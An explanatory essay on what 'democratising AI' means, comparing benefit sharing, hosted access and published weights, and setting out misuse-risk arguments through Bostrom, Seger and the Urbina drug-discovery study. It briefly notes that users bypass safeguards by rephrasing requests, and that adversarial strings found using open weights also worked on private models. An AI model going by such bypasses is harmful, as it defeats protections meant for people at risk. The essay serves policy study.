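# Safe and risky ways of democratising AI: sharing benefits, widening use and releasing capabilities

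## What people mean by democratising AI

Democratising AI means spreading its use, development, profits or governance more widely. Many companies, governments and campaigners promise to do this, but they mean different things by it. Microsoft declared in 2016 that it would take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all", partly by building AI features into every application. Stability AI, a start-up, let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, under the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has used the word to talk about money, saying it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya et al., 2023) collected these statements and concluded that people were using the same word to discuss different things.

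Governments talk more often about sharing AI's benefits. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" as one of its three fundamental principles, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025).

These promises differ in what they give people. A dividend cheque is little direct help to someone planning a cyberattack, while a downloadable model might help them a good deal. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

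Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights, the luck of where a person is born and the shared knowledge behind every invention. They separate this claim from any right to a say in how the technology is run, and from the case for controlling its risks. They also leave the means open, mentioning released models, free services and state provision as possible routes. Their paper, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, opens with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, which led to many preventable deaths. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use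 the patent without paying royalties. Seat belts are an imperfect analogy for AI, however, because some AI systems are useful to attackers.

### Models, weights and access

An AI model is software that has learned its behaviour from data. The models discussed here are mostly general-purpose ones, which can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas older systems did one job. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other people reuse, modify or adapt the model.

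Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adapts the model to a purpose such as reading X-rays. It needs much less computing. Anyone who obtains the weights, whether a hospital or a person who wants to remove the model's refusals, can therefore change what the model does without paying to repeat pre-training.

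Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train or run AI models, so a model that is free to download can still be expensive to use on a large scale.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some affect the model's weights, as when developers remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as software that screens questions and answers, or monitoring that lets a company cut off abusive customers. None of these is fully reliable, so developers use several together. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

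How much of this protection remains depends on how the developer releases the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Every request passes through the provider's filters, and the provider can change the terms or withdraw the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone who does so can bypass the outer safeguards and try to train away the inner ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models have significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with few resources, but that nobody can recall them and their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

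Even if a hosted model's weights stay private, a developer can transfer some of its abilities to another model through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher".

One more term comes up in almost every argument about release. A technology is dual-use when it is useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, a shorter companion to the 2023 paper, gives Stable Diffusion as the example: it makes art, and with easy modifications it makes fake and damaging pictures of real people. (In security policy the word often has the narrower meaning of "civilian and military".)

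### The four senses of democratisation

Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that AI companies mean by the word.

Democratising the use of AI means making AI systems easier for many people to use, much as people spoke of democratising 3D printers when these became cheap and simple enough for the public. The main goal is to spread the benefits, which range from entertainment and faster office work to medical advice for people who live far from a doctor. A second goal is feedback, because a wide release reveals some uses and abuses that the developer did not foresee. The methods are lower prices, simple interfaces, help for organisations that want to adopt AI and, in some regions, better internet connections. Where misuse is a worry, a developer can release weaker versions first and watch what happens before releasing a stronger one.

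This is also the sense that critics find least substantial. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that "democratization" in the industry usually means broad access to AI for businesses, not control or joint design by the communities concerned. Users lease access from an owner who keeps control. The paper quotes an early OpenAI statement that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI once it is built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

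Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. Its supporters hope for faster innovation and for products that suit people beyond the narrow group who work at leading laboratories. Stability AI's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". Supporters also hope that outside researchers will find flaws that a company's own staff would miss. Publishing a model's weights is the best-known method, but companies and governments can also pay for compute, teach skills or offer tools that let people build models without writing code. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, in a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face and funded by the French government.

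A developer can share a model without publishing it in full, for example by hosting it for users, letting approved researchers download it, or releasing only some components. Seger and colleagues warn against judging these arrangements by their stated intent. In 2023 Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others it approved case by case, but a week later the weights were circulating publicly. Google withheld the code for a technique that clones visual styles, citing possible misuse. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion and published the result.

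Democratising profits means distributing widely and fairly the value that goes to the organisations that build and control advanced AI. The aims include keeping the gap between AI-leading and other countries from widening, softening the effects of job losses, and paying something back for the human work used to train models. The value could be shared through philanthropy or state taxation, possibly with a universal basic income. Firms could also promise in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. Musicians, artists and programmers could earn licence fees when developers train on their work. Seger's shorter piece calls this third sense the democratisation of "benefits", and also counts the gains of communities that adopt AI, not just those that build it.

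Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared. One reason to do so is that a company acting alone under competitive pressure may take a risk that falls on everyone else. Seger and colleagues compare this to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to BP's cost-cutting. Wider influence is also a matter of fairness, and reasonable people differ on some of the questions involved, such as how much risk is acceptable.

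Some methods have a stronger claim to legitimacy than others. Legislatures and regulators already exist, but their reach does not extend beyond democratic societies. Bodies that bring together companies, academics and civil society can work internationally, but their agreements so far are not binding. Participants in open consultations tend to be self-selected, so the results may not represent everyone else's views. Seger and colleagues see more promise in representative deliberation, in which a random sample of people, balanced to resemble the whole population, hears from experts and then makes recommendations. Meta has run such exercises, including one on a near-global scale. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) covers only the governance sense, in more detail, and looks for democratic ways to make decisions throughout AI development and use. It also refers to the Democracy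 Levels Framework, which grades participation from minimal consultation to substantive collective control.

### When two senses conflict

If most of the public wants access to a certain kind of AI system restricted, democratic governance must take that preference into account. But the restriction would hinder the democratisation of development, which requires models that people can access and modify. Supporters and opponents of the restriction could therefore both be defending democracy, in different senses of the word.

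Mostaque defended the release of Stable Diffusion as a way to avoid having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger points out the irony that one company had decided for everybody that a dual-use system should be freely available. The release widened use and development, but it is doubtful whether it made governance more democratic.

Seger and colleagues conclude from such conflicts that the first three senses are not good in themselves. All three mean improving access, either to AI systems or to the money they earn, and access can do harm as well as good. Wider use includes use by criminals, faster development may move ahead of the rules meant to keep it safe, and badly managed redistribution can worsen inequality. In their view, each is desirable when it agrees with the interests and values of the people it affects, and governance takes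 precedence because democratic procedures are the way to find that out. Democracies restrict many things, from medicines to firearms, and a democratic decision to limit access to a model would be as democratic as a decision to publish it. They call "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term because it assumes that the public would choose distribution, and they suggest "broad accessibility" when that is all someone means.

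The argument is convincing as a criticism of loose uses of the word, but weaker as a guide to action, because it relies on a procedure that mostly does not exist. A published model is available across borders at once, and no electorate includes everyone it may help or hurt. Seger and colleagues discuss remedies, including a global citizens' assembly, but until there is one with real authority, "governance should decide" will usually mean that a company or one national government decides. The argument is also in tension with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's position. If everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, some sharing is owed whatever a particular majority prefers. The two positions can be reconciled, because people can have a claim to benefit without having a claim to any particular model, and a vote could still settle what form the benefit takes.

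### Benefit sharing between countries

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give more people or countries the gains from AI. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, study international benefit sharing. They sort the options by stage of production: what goes into AI systems, the systems themselves, and the money made from them.

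Sharing resources means sharing compute, technical talent, data and information about how to train models. States could pool computing power, much as European countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise it for developers in poorer countries. Such help can produce systems that suit local languages and needs. But each resource has limited value without the others. Chips, for example, are of little use to a country with no engineers to use them.

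Sharing access includes offering apps, APIs and open-weight models and making them affordable. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access, which lower AI prices would not fix.

Sharing financial proceeds could mean cash transfers from companies, higher foreign aid paid for by taxes on AI profits, or an international fund that holds shares in AI firms and pays out dividends. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most. But it is hard to get anyone to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

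Dennis and colleagues also separate three motives for benefit sharing, and much of the disagreement about it comes from the differences between them. The first is inclusive growth, which means helping poorer countries develop. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share to win allies or markets, to reward countries that accept safety rules, or to make racing less attractive to other countries. A government that wants growth may be content with cash or cheap subscriptions, but one that wants self-determination has reason to ask for chips, skills and models it can keep, because a foreign supplier can cancel a subscription. That power to cancel may be what attracts the supplier. Dennis and colleagues therefore count coercion among the dangers of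 benefit sharing, and note that a feature that seems to weaken self-determination may seem useful for geopolitical ends.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more suspicious of the vocabulary. They write that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" can hide the extraction that produced the profits. They draw on global health, where countries that supplied genetic resources for research have usually received no share of the resulting products. Many countries of the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live) want control over AI as well as a share of the gains.

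Wiaterek and Snoeij also worked on the Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025). It defines benefit-sharing as giving people access to, and a fair share of, the income AI generates and the things it makes possible, "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer together with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Adan and colleagues thus make preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities part of benefit-sharing itself, whereas Dennis and colleagues treat added risk as a challenge that a benefit-sharing plan may face and should guard against.

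The Oxford approach can still include open models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists proposals from a related workshop, including one for governments to commit to open-weight models, shared datasets, compute credits and patent pools. The proposed models are resource-efficient baselines for fields such as health and farming, with safeguards on openness. The proposals leave the hard part open, because they do not define where a useful baseline model ends and a dangerous capability begins.

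### Benefits and power

In discussions of AI diplomacy, "benefit-sharing" has a narrower meaning than usual. It refers to sharing that leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, while "power-sharing" noticeably changes that balance. Providing aid money, medical technology or monitored access to a model normally counts as benefit-sharing. Power-sharing normally includes handing over the weights of a leading model, offensive military technology, or a veto over what a developer may build and release.

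The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power explains why some bargains fail. A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme in return for subscriptions has only the provider's word that the service will continue, so it may reasonably ask for something the provider cannot take back. Sharing power could also help if a single country or company is becoming too dominant. But those who draw the distinction admit that it is fuzzy. Money is the standard example of a benefit, yet a very large transfer that the giver cannot reverse begins to look like power, so the size of a transfer and whether it can be revoked matter at least as much as what is shared.

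### How the schemes fit together

The table puts each kind of sharing where it fits best in the three schemes. Some placements are approximate because the schemes address different questions.

| What is shared | Seger and colleagues | Dennis and colleagues | Adan and colleagues | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or ownership | Profits | Financial proceeds | Redistribution | Small, unless the transfer is very large and irreversible |
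| Things an AI system has produced | No separate sense; a way to spread the benefits of restricted use | No separate option; closest to applications for public goods | No separate pillar; part of AI's "gains" | Usually small |
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Use; partly development | Access | Technology transfer, within safety limits | Limited, because the provider can withdraw it |
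| Compute, data, skills and know-how | Development | Resources | Technology transfer and capacity-building | Grows with the amount |
| Model weights | Development; also use | Access | Technology transfer, unless non-proliferation forbids it | Potentially large for the most capable models |
| Decisions about AI | Governance, which takes precedence | Not an option for sharing, but a recommended next step | Not one of the three pillars | Large if the say is binding |

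The sharpest disagreement is over whether access is a benefit. Dennis and colleagues say it is, so they count offering a free chatbot in a new country or releasing a downloadable model as benefit sharing. Seger and colleagues class both as use and development, and keep the distribution of wealth as a separate category. Seger renames that third category "benefits", which gives "benefit sharing" two meanings. A company that gives its chatbot away and keeps all the profit has shared benefits in the broad sense that includes access, but has barely begun to in the narrow sense of distributing wealth. The broad sense is more common in international policy, and more useful as long as the speaker says which benefit is meant.

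The three options that Dennis and colleagues set out also omit decision-making, which Seger and colleagues put at the top of their scheme. Dennis and colleagues separately recommend that poorer countries be represented where the rules are made, but a country could receive every item on the benefit-sharing list and still have no say in what the leading developers build.

All three schemes also group together things that differ in ways that matter for safety. Dennis and colleagues count both an app and a set of published weights as "access", although they note that some forms of access are practically impossible to reverse and recommend controlled access to limit risk. In Seger and colleagues, "use" covers the person who operates a drug-discovery system, but the patient who takes the resulting medicine appears only in a remark that a few designated users could run a risky system for everyone's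 good.

### Five forms of sharing

Democratising AI can take five forms, which differ in what the recipient ends up holding. Sharing proceeds means distributing money or ownership derived from AI, such as tax revenue, dividends or shares. Sharing results means distributing what an AI system has produced, such as a medicine or a database. Neither of these changes who can run the system.

The other three spread some of that ability. Hosted access lets people use a model that stays on the provider's computers. It includes trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted version. Sharing development resources gives people compute, data, skills or technical knowledge they can use to build or adapt their own models. Publishing weights gives people the model itself.

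Governance concerns who chooses among the five forms of democratising AI, and on what terms. That question arises with each form, and includes who sets the size of a dividend, who vets the trusted users, and who may decide to publish a file that nobody can take back. Governance is not itself a sixth form, because it distributes nothing that an AI system makes or does.

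## Why sharing benefits may be safer than spreading capabilities

The five forms of sharing, from dividends to published weights, contribute unequally to capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to do what an advanced AI system can do, including the harmful things. A common argument in AI policy starts from that difference. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can enjoy many of the benefits of a technology without holding the technology itself.
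2. Some capabilities let a few people do great harm, so the risk grows with the number of people who hold them.
3. Nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.
4. So where a capability is dangerous, it is safer to spread its benefits and leave the capability in few hands.

The conclusion applies only to dangerous capabilities, which most software lacks. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open publication had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They thought the models available in 2023 probably did not pose the most extreme dangers, but advised developers to plan for the possibility that the next generation would.

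### Benefits without the capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example from biology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). DNA synthesis machines make genetic material to order. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine. A laboratory would still get the DNA it needed for a vaccine, but someone who wanted the genome of a dangerous virus would have to get the order past the company.

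A hosted AI model resembles the synthesis service, and a published model resembles the machine. Sharing results restricts access further, because the public receives only the product. *Democratising AI*, by Seger and colleagues, notes that some tools are directly useful to only a few specialists, so restricting them has little effect on everyone else.

Other benefits are harder to separate from the model. In their paper on open-sourcing, Seger and colleagues look for other ways to achieve three expected benefits of openness: outsiders can check a model for faults, more people can improve it, and control does not rest with a few companies. Independent auditors could have privileged access, and developers could pay bounties to people who report dangerous behaviour. Programmers could connect a hosted model to their own services through plug-ins that the developer or an auditor reviews first.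 Vetted partners could download uniquely fingerprinted copies of the weights.

These substitutes are incomplete. Research into a model's inner workings needs nearly full access to it. A company that chooses which researchers to admit may favour those who suit its commercial interests, so Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide. To spread control, they mainly propose democratic governance of AI, which mostly does not exist yet. The first premise is therefore true of many benefits, but not of independence from the supplier, which a country or programmer cannot get through the supplier's service.

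### Risk and the number of holders

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), connects openness with the number of potential attackers. In its hypothetical example, engineering a microbe that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap, while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent actors, somebody would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, as blackmail, in a war or out of apocalyptic conviction. The chance of avoiding this would fall as more actors gained the technology. Advanced AI might produce a similar imbalance between attack and defence in some other field.

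This was one of many considerations in the paper, which does not argue against openness in general. Bostrom expected more open research to have mostly good effects in the short and medium term, because free software and ideas reach more people at little extra cost. He worried about the period around the arrival of AI far more capable than people.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates why it matters how many people have a dangerous capability. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass were enough to make a nuclear bomb. Most people would never build one, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million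 belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would commit mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, and whom punishment would therefore not deter.

The chance that someone will attack with a capability rises with the number of people who hold it. If, for illustration, each holder has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance that at least one of N holders attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, which is about 0.1% for a thousand holders, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. If a single attack would be catastrophic, giving the capability to a billion more people after the first ten million adds almost no risk. But if each attack does limited damage, total expected harm keeps rising in proportion to the number of holders.

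The danger also depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it can do. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make a bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom's reasoning suggests that moderate restrictions on the most destructive technologies may do little to reduce risk. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass destruction might reduce the risk from these technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, and over most of that range half as many attackers would still be enough to cause a catastrophe. Halving the number of people who hold the weapon should have the same small effect. A restriction on the worst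 capabilities must therefore either keep the number of holders very low or screen them well. Bostrom thinks screening could help in the early years of a technology, when using it still takes expertise and special equipment.

Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The warning is relevant because Bostrom's general remedy is drastic, combining far stronger global governance with surveillance close enough to stop almost any individual who prepares an attack. He treats limits on access as partial protection, which works only if a dangerous activity depends on something scarce, not on common items such as glass and batteries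 that would be hopeless to ban.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI does have a scarce ingredient, advanced chips, which they compare to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. They want states to keep these chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their non-proliferation policy has three parts. Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI security means safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies can refuse orders for known pathogens. The paper also lists open-weight AI among the things that increase the risk.

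The need for chips is a bigger barrier to building a leading model than to using one. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Answering a 750-word prompt with the finished model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Someone looking for a flaw in a power company's software might need only a few answers. A policy that tracks chips will therefore miss most small users of a published model.

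### Why a release is hard to undo

When a software company fixes a dangerous fault, its customers usually want the update because it makes the product better. Safety updates to AI models, however, often remove an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues point out that the developer of a published model cannot make anyone update it, and that malicious users have the least reason to do so.

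Publication can also weaken the protection of models that remain private. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. As Seger and colleagues report, the same strings also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. A developer's decision to publish can thus raise the misuse risk of a competitor's product. (Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use AI to hurt others.)

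Because release is irreversible, there is some value in waiting. A developer who keeps a model private this year can still publish it next year, when defences may be better. But people who could have used the model go without it, and the delay gives defenders limited time because equally powerful models become cheaper to train. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, the most powerful model of its kind in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. By September 2022, an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000. If others can soon build an equivalent model, the benefit of withholding one depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

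### Two routes from sharing to risk

Dennis and colleagues write that benefit sharing can increase risk by making misuse easier or by making AI development more competitive.

Both governments and criminals could misuse AI systems. A state might use one for intrusive surveillance, and either might use one to develop weapons. Wider access adds potential attackers and makes oversight harder, because it is difficult to keep security standards uniform across many holders. The resulting harm would cross borders. It could fall hardest on the low- and middle-income countries that benefit sharing is supposed to help, because they have fewer resources for prevention and response.

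Competition can be dangerous even if nobody means any harm. Sharing chips, engineers or training methods lets more developers compete at the frontier, which is often the purpose. But a developer with close rivals has more reason to cut its safety tests short and release first. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes a team that has built a highly advanced system and needs six more months to make it controllable. A team with a long lead can take the six months. If its rivals have the same algorithms and are only weeks behind, pausing lets a less careful team take the lead. The same problem arises if the safety measures make the system slower, for instance by a factor of a hundred. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards, and less likely to agree on a delay.

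Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm from either route could outweigh the international benefits. Their warning covers only sharing that widens access to developing or using highly capable systems, so it excludes ordinary cash payments. But they note that recipients can spend money on AI resources. A very large payment to a government with its own AI programme could help to finance an arms race, although a payment to a poor household will not start one.

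Their report presents two options as low-risk steps that could begin immediately. Rich countries could pay for digital infrastructure, such as broadband networks and mobile-phone towers, which is useful even to people who never use AI. Governments, companies and international bodies could also support narrow applications in fields such as health care, farming and public services. Cash payments are not included, perhaps because they expect large-scale payments to meet more legal and logistical obstacles than access to software does.

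### A formula for added misuse

Misuse risk can be broken down into parts, which makes it easier to see where two people disagree. As a rough guide:

Added harm = N × q × Δp × L − D

- N is the number of people who gain access.
- q is the share of them who intend harm.
- Δp is the added chance that such a person succeeds, after safeguards, compared with what the person could already do.
- L is the average loss when an attack succeeds.
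- D is the harm that defenders prevent with the same access.

The result is the marginal risk of a form of sharing, meaning the misuse risk it adds beyond what people could do without it. It can be negative if defenders gain more than attackers. The formula leaves out accidents and competitive racing, so it covers only one of Dennis and colleagues' two routes.

Δp and D are the hardest to estimate. Seger and colleagues use Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's list of factors that affect whether publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. Δp depends on whether attackers could have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. D depends on how many people will work on defences, whether good solutions exist and how easily they spread. By these criteria, openness tends to work well for ordinary software, because attackers find many flaws without help, and a patch usually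 solves the problem and installs automatically. Faults in an AI model are harder to find, and fixes often work only partly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that openness will favour attackers more as models become more capable. Seger and colleagues agree, but expect the balance to vary with the model and its use.

A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off between the number of users and the quality of the safeguards. Two companies offer equally capable models. One hosts its model behind safeguards that stop 99% of harmful attempts, and the other publishes its model without any safeguards.

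| | Hosted model with safeguards | Published model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who attempt harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful attempts, at one per person | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of attempts stopped | 99% | 0% |
| Unblocked attempts | 100 | 100 |

The published model has a hundredth of the hosted model's users but yields as many unblocked attempts. The comparison also depends heavily on the hosted model's safeguards. If they stopped only 90% of attempts, 1,000 would get through, ten times as many as with the published model. A hosted model with weak safeguards and a vast number of users can therefore be riskier than a published model with far fewer users.

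The example assumes that bad intent is equally common among both models' users and that each person makes the same number of attempts. Neither is likely. People with bad intentions have a reason to prefer the published model, because it is unguarded. If they were ten times as common among its users, at one in 10,000, there would be 1,000 unblocked attempts on it, compared with 100 on the hosted model. Some people blocked by the hosted model might also switch. If a tenth of those 9,900 people tried the published model instead, they would add 990 unblocked attempts. The hosted model's safeguards would work as well as before but prevent less harm, because people could use the alternative. These numbers are invented, and only measurements of actual misuse, such as misuse of the open-weight model Kimi K3, can replace them.

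A filter that stops 99% of attempts may stop far fewer than 99% of determined attackers, who can keep trying unless the provider notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Judging each release by its marginal risk also overlooks how risk accumulates. Once a capable model is public, releasing a slightly better one adds little risk, and so does releasing the next. Each developer can correctly describe its own contribution as small while the total risk keeps growing.

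### What makes access more or less risky

"Access" covers arrangements with very different risks. Five properties account for much of the variation, and each affects a different part of the formula.

A model built for one task, such as predicting crop disease, is easier to test than a general-purpose one and usually has fewer harmful uses. But a narrow model in a dangerous field can be riskier than a general one in a harmless field. Seger and colleagues mention specialised pharmaceutical software that researchers showed could help design chemical weapons.

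A provider can share a model that is one or more generations behind its best. If similar models are already common, sharing it adds little to a malicious user's chance of success. But an older model isn't necessarily safe. Seger and colleagues use the term "highly capable" instead of "frontier" because a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one has overtaken it.

A provider may monitor requests as they arrive, audit them occasionally, or barely check them. A company that offers fine-tuning through a programming interface can also inspect the training examples customers submit. But monitoring reduces privacy and independence. Dennis and colleagues warn that when outsiders can see how a country uses shared computing power, its developers may be less free to pursue their own goals.

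If access is revocable rather than permanent, a provider can limit how long abuse continues and respond to dangers it discovers after release. But the contract clause that lets a provider withdraw access for safety can also let it coerce users by threatening to cut them off.

Providers can limit how quickly a model runs, or how many copies a customer can run at once. These limits hinder attacks that require heavy use of the model, such as attempts to break into thousands of computers, but they do little to stop a person who needs only one good answer.

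These properties can matter more than the form of sharing. Publishing the weights of an old model that only identifies plant diseases may create almost no misuse risk, while unmonitored hosted access to a leading general-purpose model may create a lot. The usual ranking, in which sharing money is safest and releasing weights is riskiest, holds when the underlying capability is the same.

### Where the premises come under strain

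In medicine, the benefit is easy to separate from the capability, because a patient needs the drug but not the software that found it. Separating them is harder in computer security, because repairing the flaws in a hospital's network takes much the same ability as exploiting them. Anthropic responded by offering one model at two levels of access, as Claude Mythos for vetted organisations and Claude Fable for the general public.

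The premise that risk rises with the number of actors who have a capability assumes that the main danger comes from small actors. Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities also includes situations where a few powerful states have strong reasons to strike first. Limiting a technology to a few actors does not remove those reasons, and it may concentrate power, a central objection in the 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models.

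A shared benefit can also become a capability over time. Chips and training given as development aid may later become the basis of an independent AI programme, and this could happen under the New Delhi charter on sharing computing power and skills. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, raised the same problem, because help with reactors could later support a weapons programme.

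Finally, under this conclusion, people would go without a capability and receive its benefits instead. A company can restrict access immediately and on its own, but the benefits may depend on its promise to share profits it has not yet earned. The Windfall Clause faces this problem.

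## Drug discovery: sharing the medicines and restricting the tool

Drug discovery is the standard example of sharing results. An AI system that proposes new drugs is directly useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but it could also help someone find toxins for chemical weapons. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that a "designated user" could run such a system in a controlled setting for the good of the community, and the medicines could go to anyone who needs them.

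A government might appoint these users through licences, which could cover researchers who study the system as well as those who use it. But the proposal is only a sketch, and it leaves open whether the designated user should be a company, a university or a public laboratory, and who would ensure that patients can afford the medicines.

### A search for toxic molecules

The worry about chemical weapons draws on a study that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. In response, Urbina's team had its own program generate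 molecules similar to a known nerve agent. In less than six hours on an ordinary computer, the program produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent.

The 40,000 substances are only suggestions on a computer, and the team made and tested none of them. It stopped narrowing down the list because Urbina and his chief executive, Sean Ekins, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. An attacker would still have to make a substance and use it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice, and that regulation could be premature without evidence that the software readily helps. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has enough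 chemical warfare agents. If making a weapon is the hard part, a longer list of candidates adds little to an attacker's chance of success. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

The study also poses a problem for the designated-user proposal. Urbina's team was the sort of user that a government would license, and it needed only public data, some programming and an old Mac. Restricting one company's program would not stop a capable chemist from building another. Urbina and colleagues recommended milder measures. Developers could check people's credentials before giving them sensitive models or data, or offer hosted access that steers the software away from toxic molecules and caps the number a user can generate. These measures would give many more researchers access than designating a single laboratory would.

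### AlphaFold, AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2

Developers of biological AI have made very different choices about what to release. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Shape largely determines what a protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years. In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted shapes, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million shapes, which anyone can use, including drug companies.

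The database is a clear case of sharing results, because a scientist can look up a protein without running the model. When Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the prize committee noted that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaFold helped the researchers find a new molecule that blocks CDK20, a human protein. Such molecules are starting points for drugs, and most never become medicines.

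But DeepMind also published the model's code and weights, so AlphaFold does not show how much science would have gained from the database alone. The database contains only structures that have already been predicted, so a scientist who has just designed a new protein needs the model.

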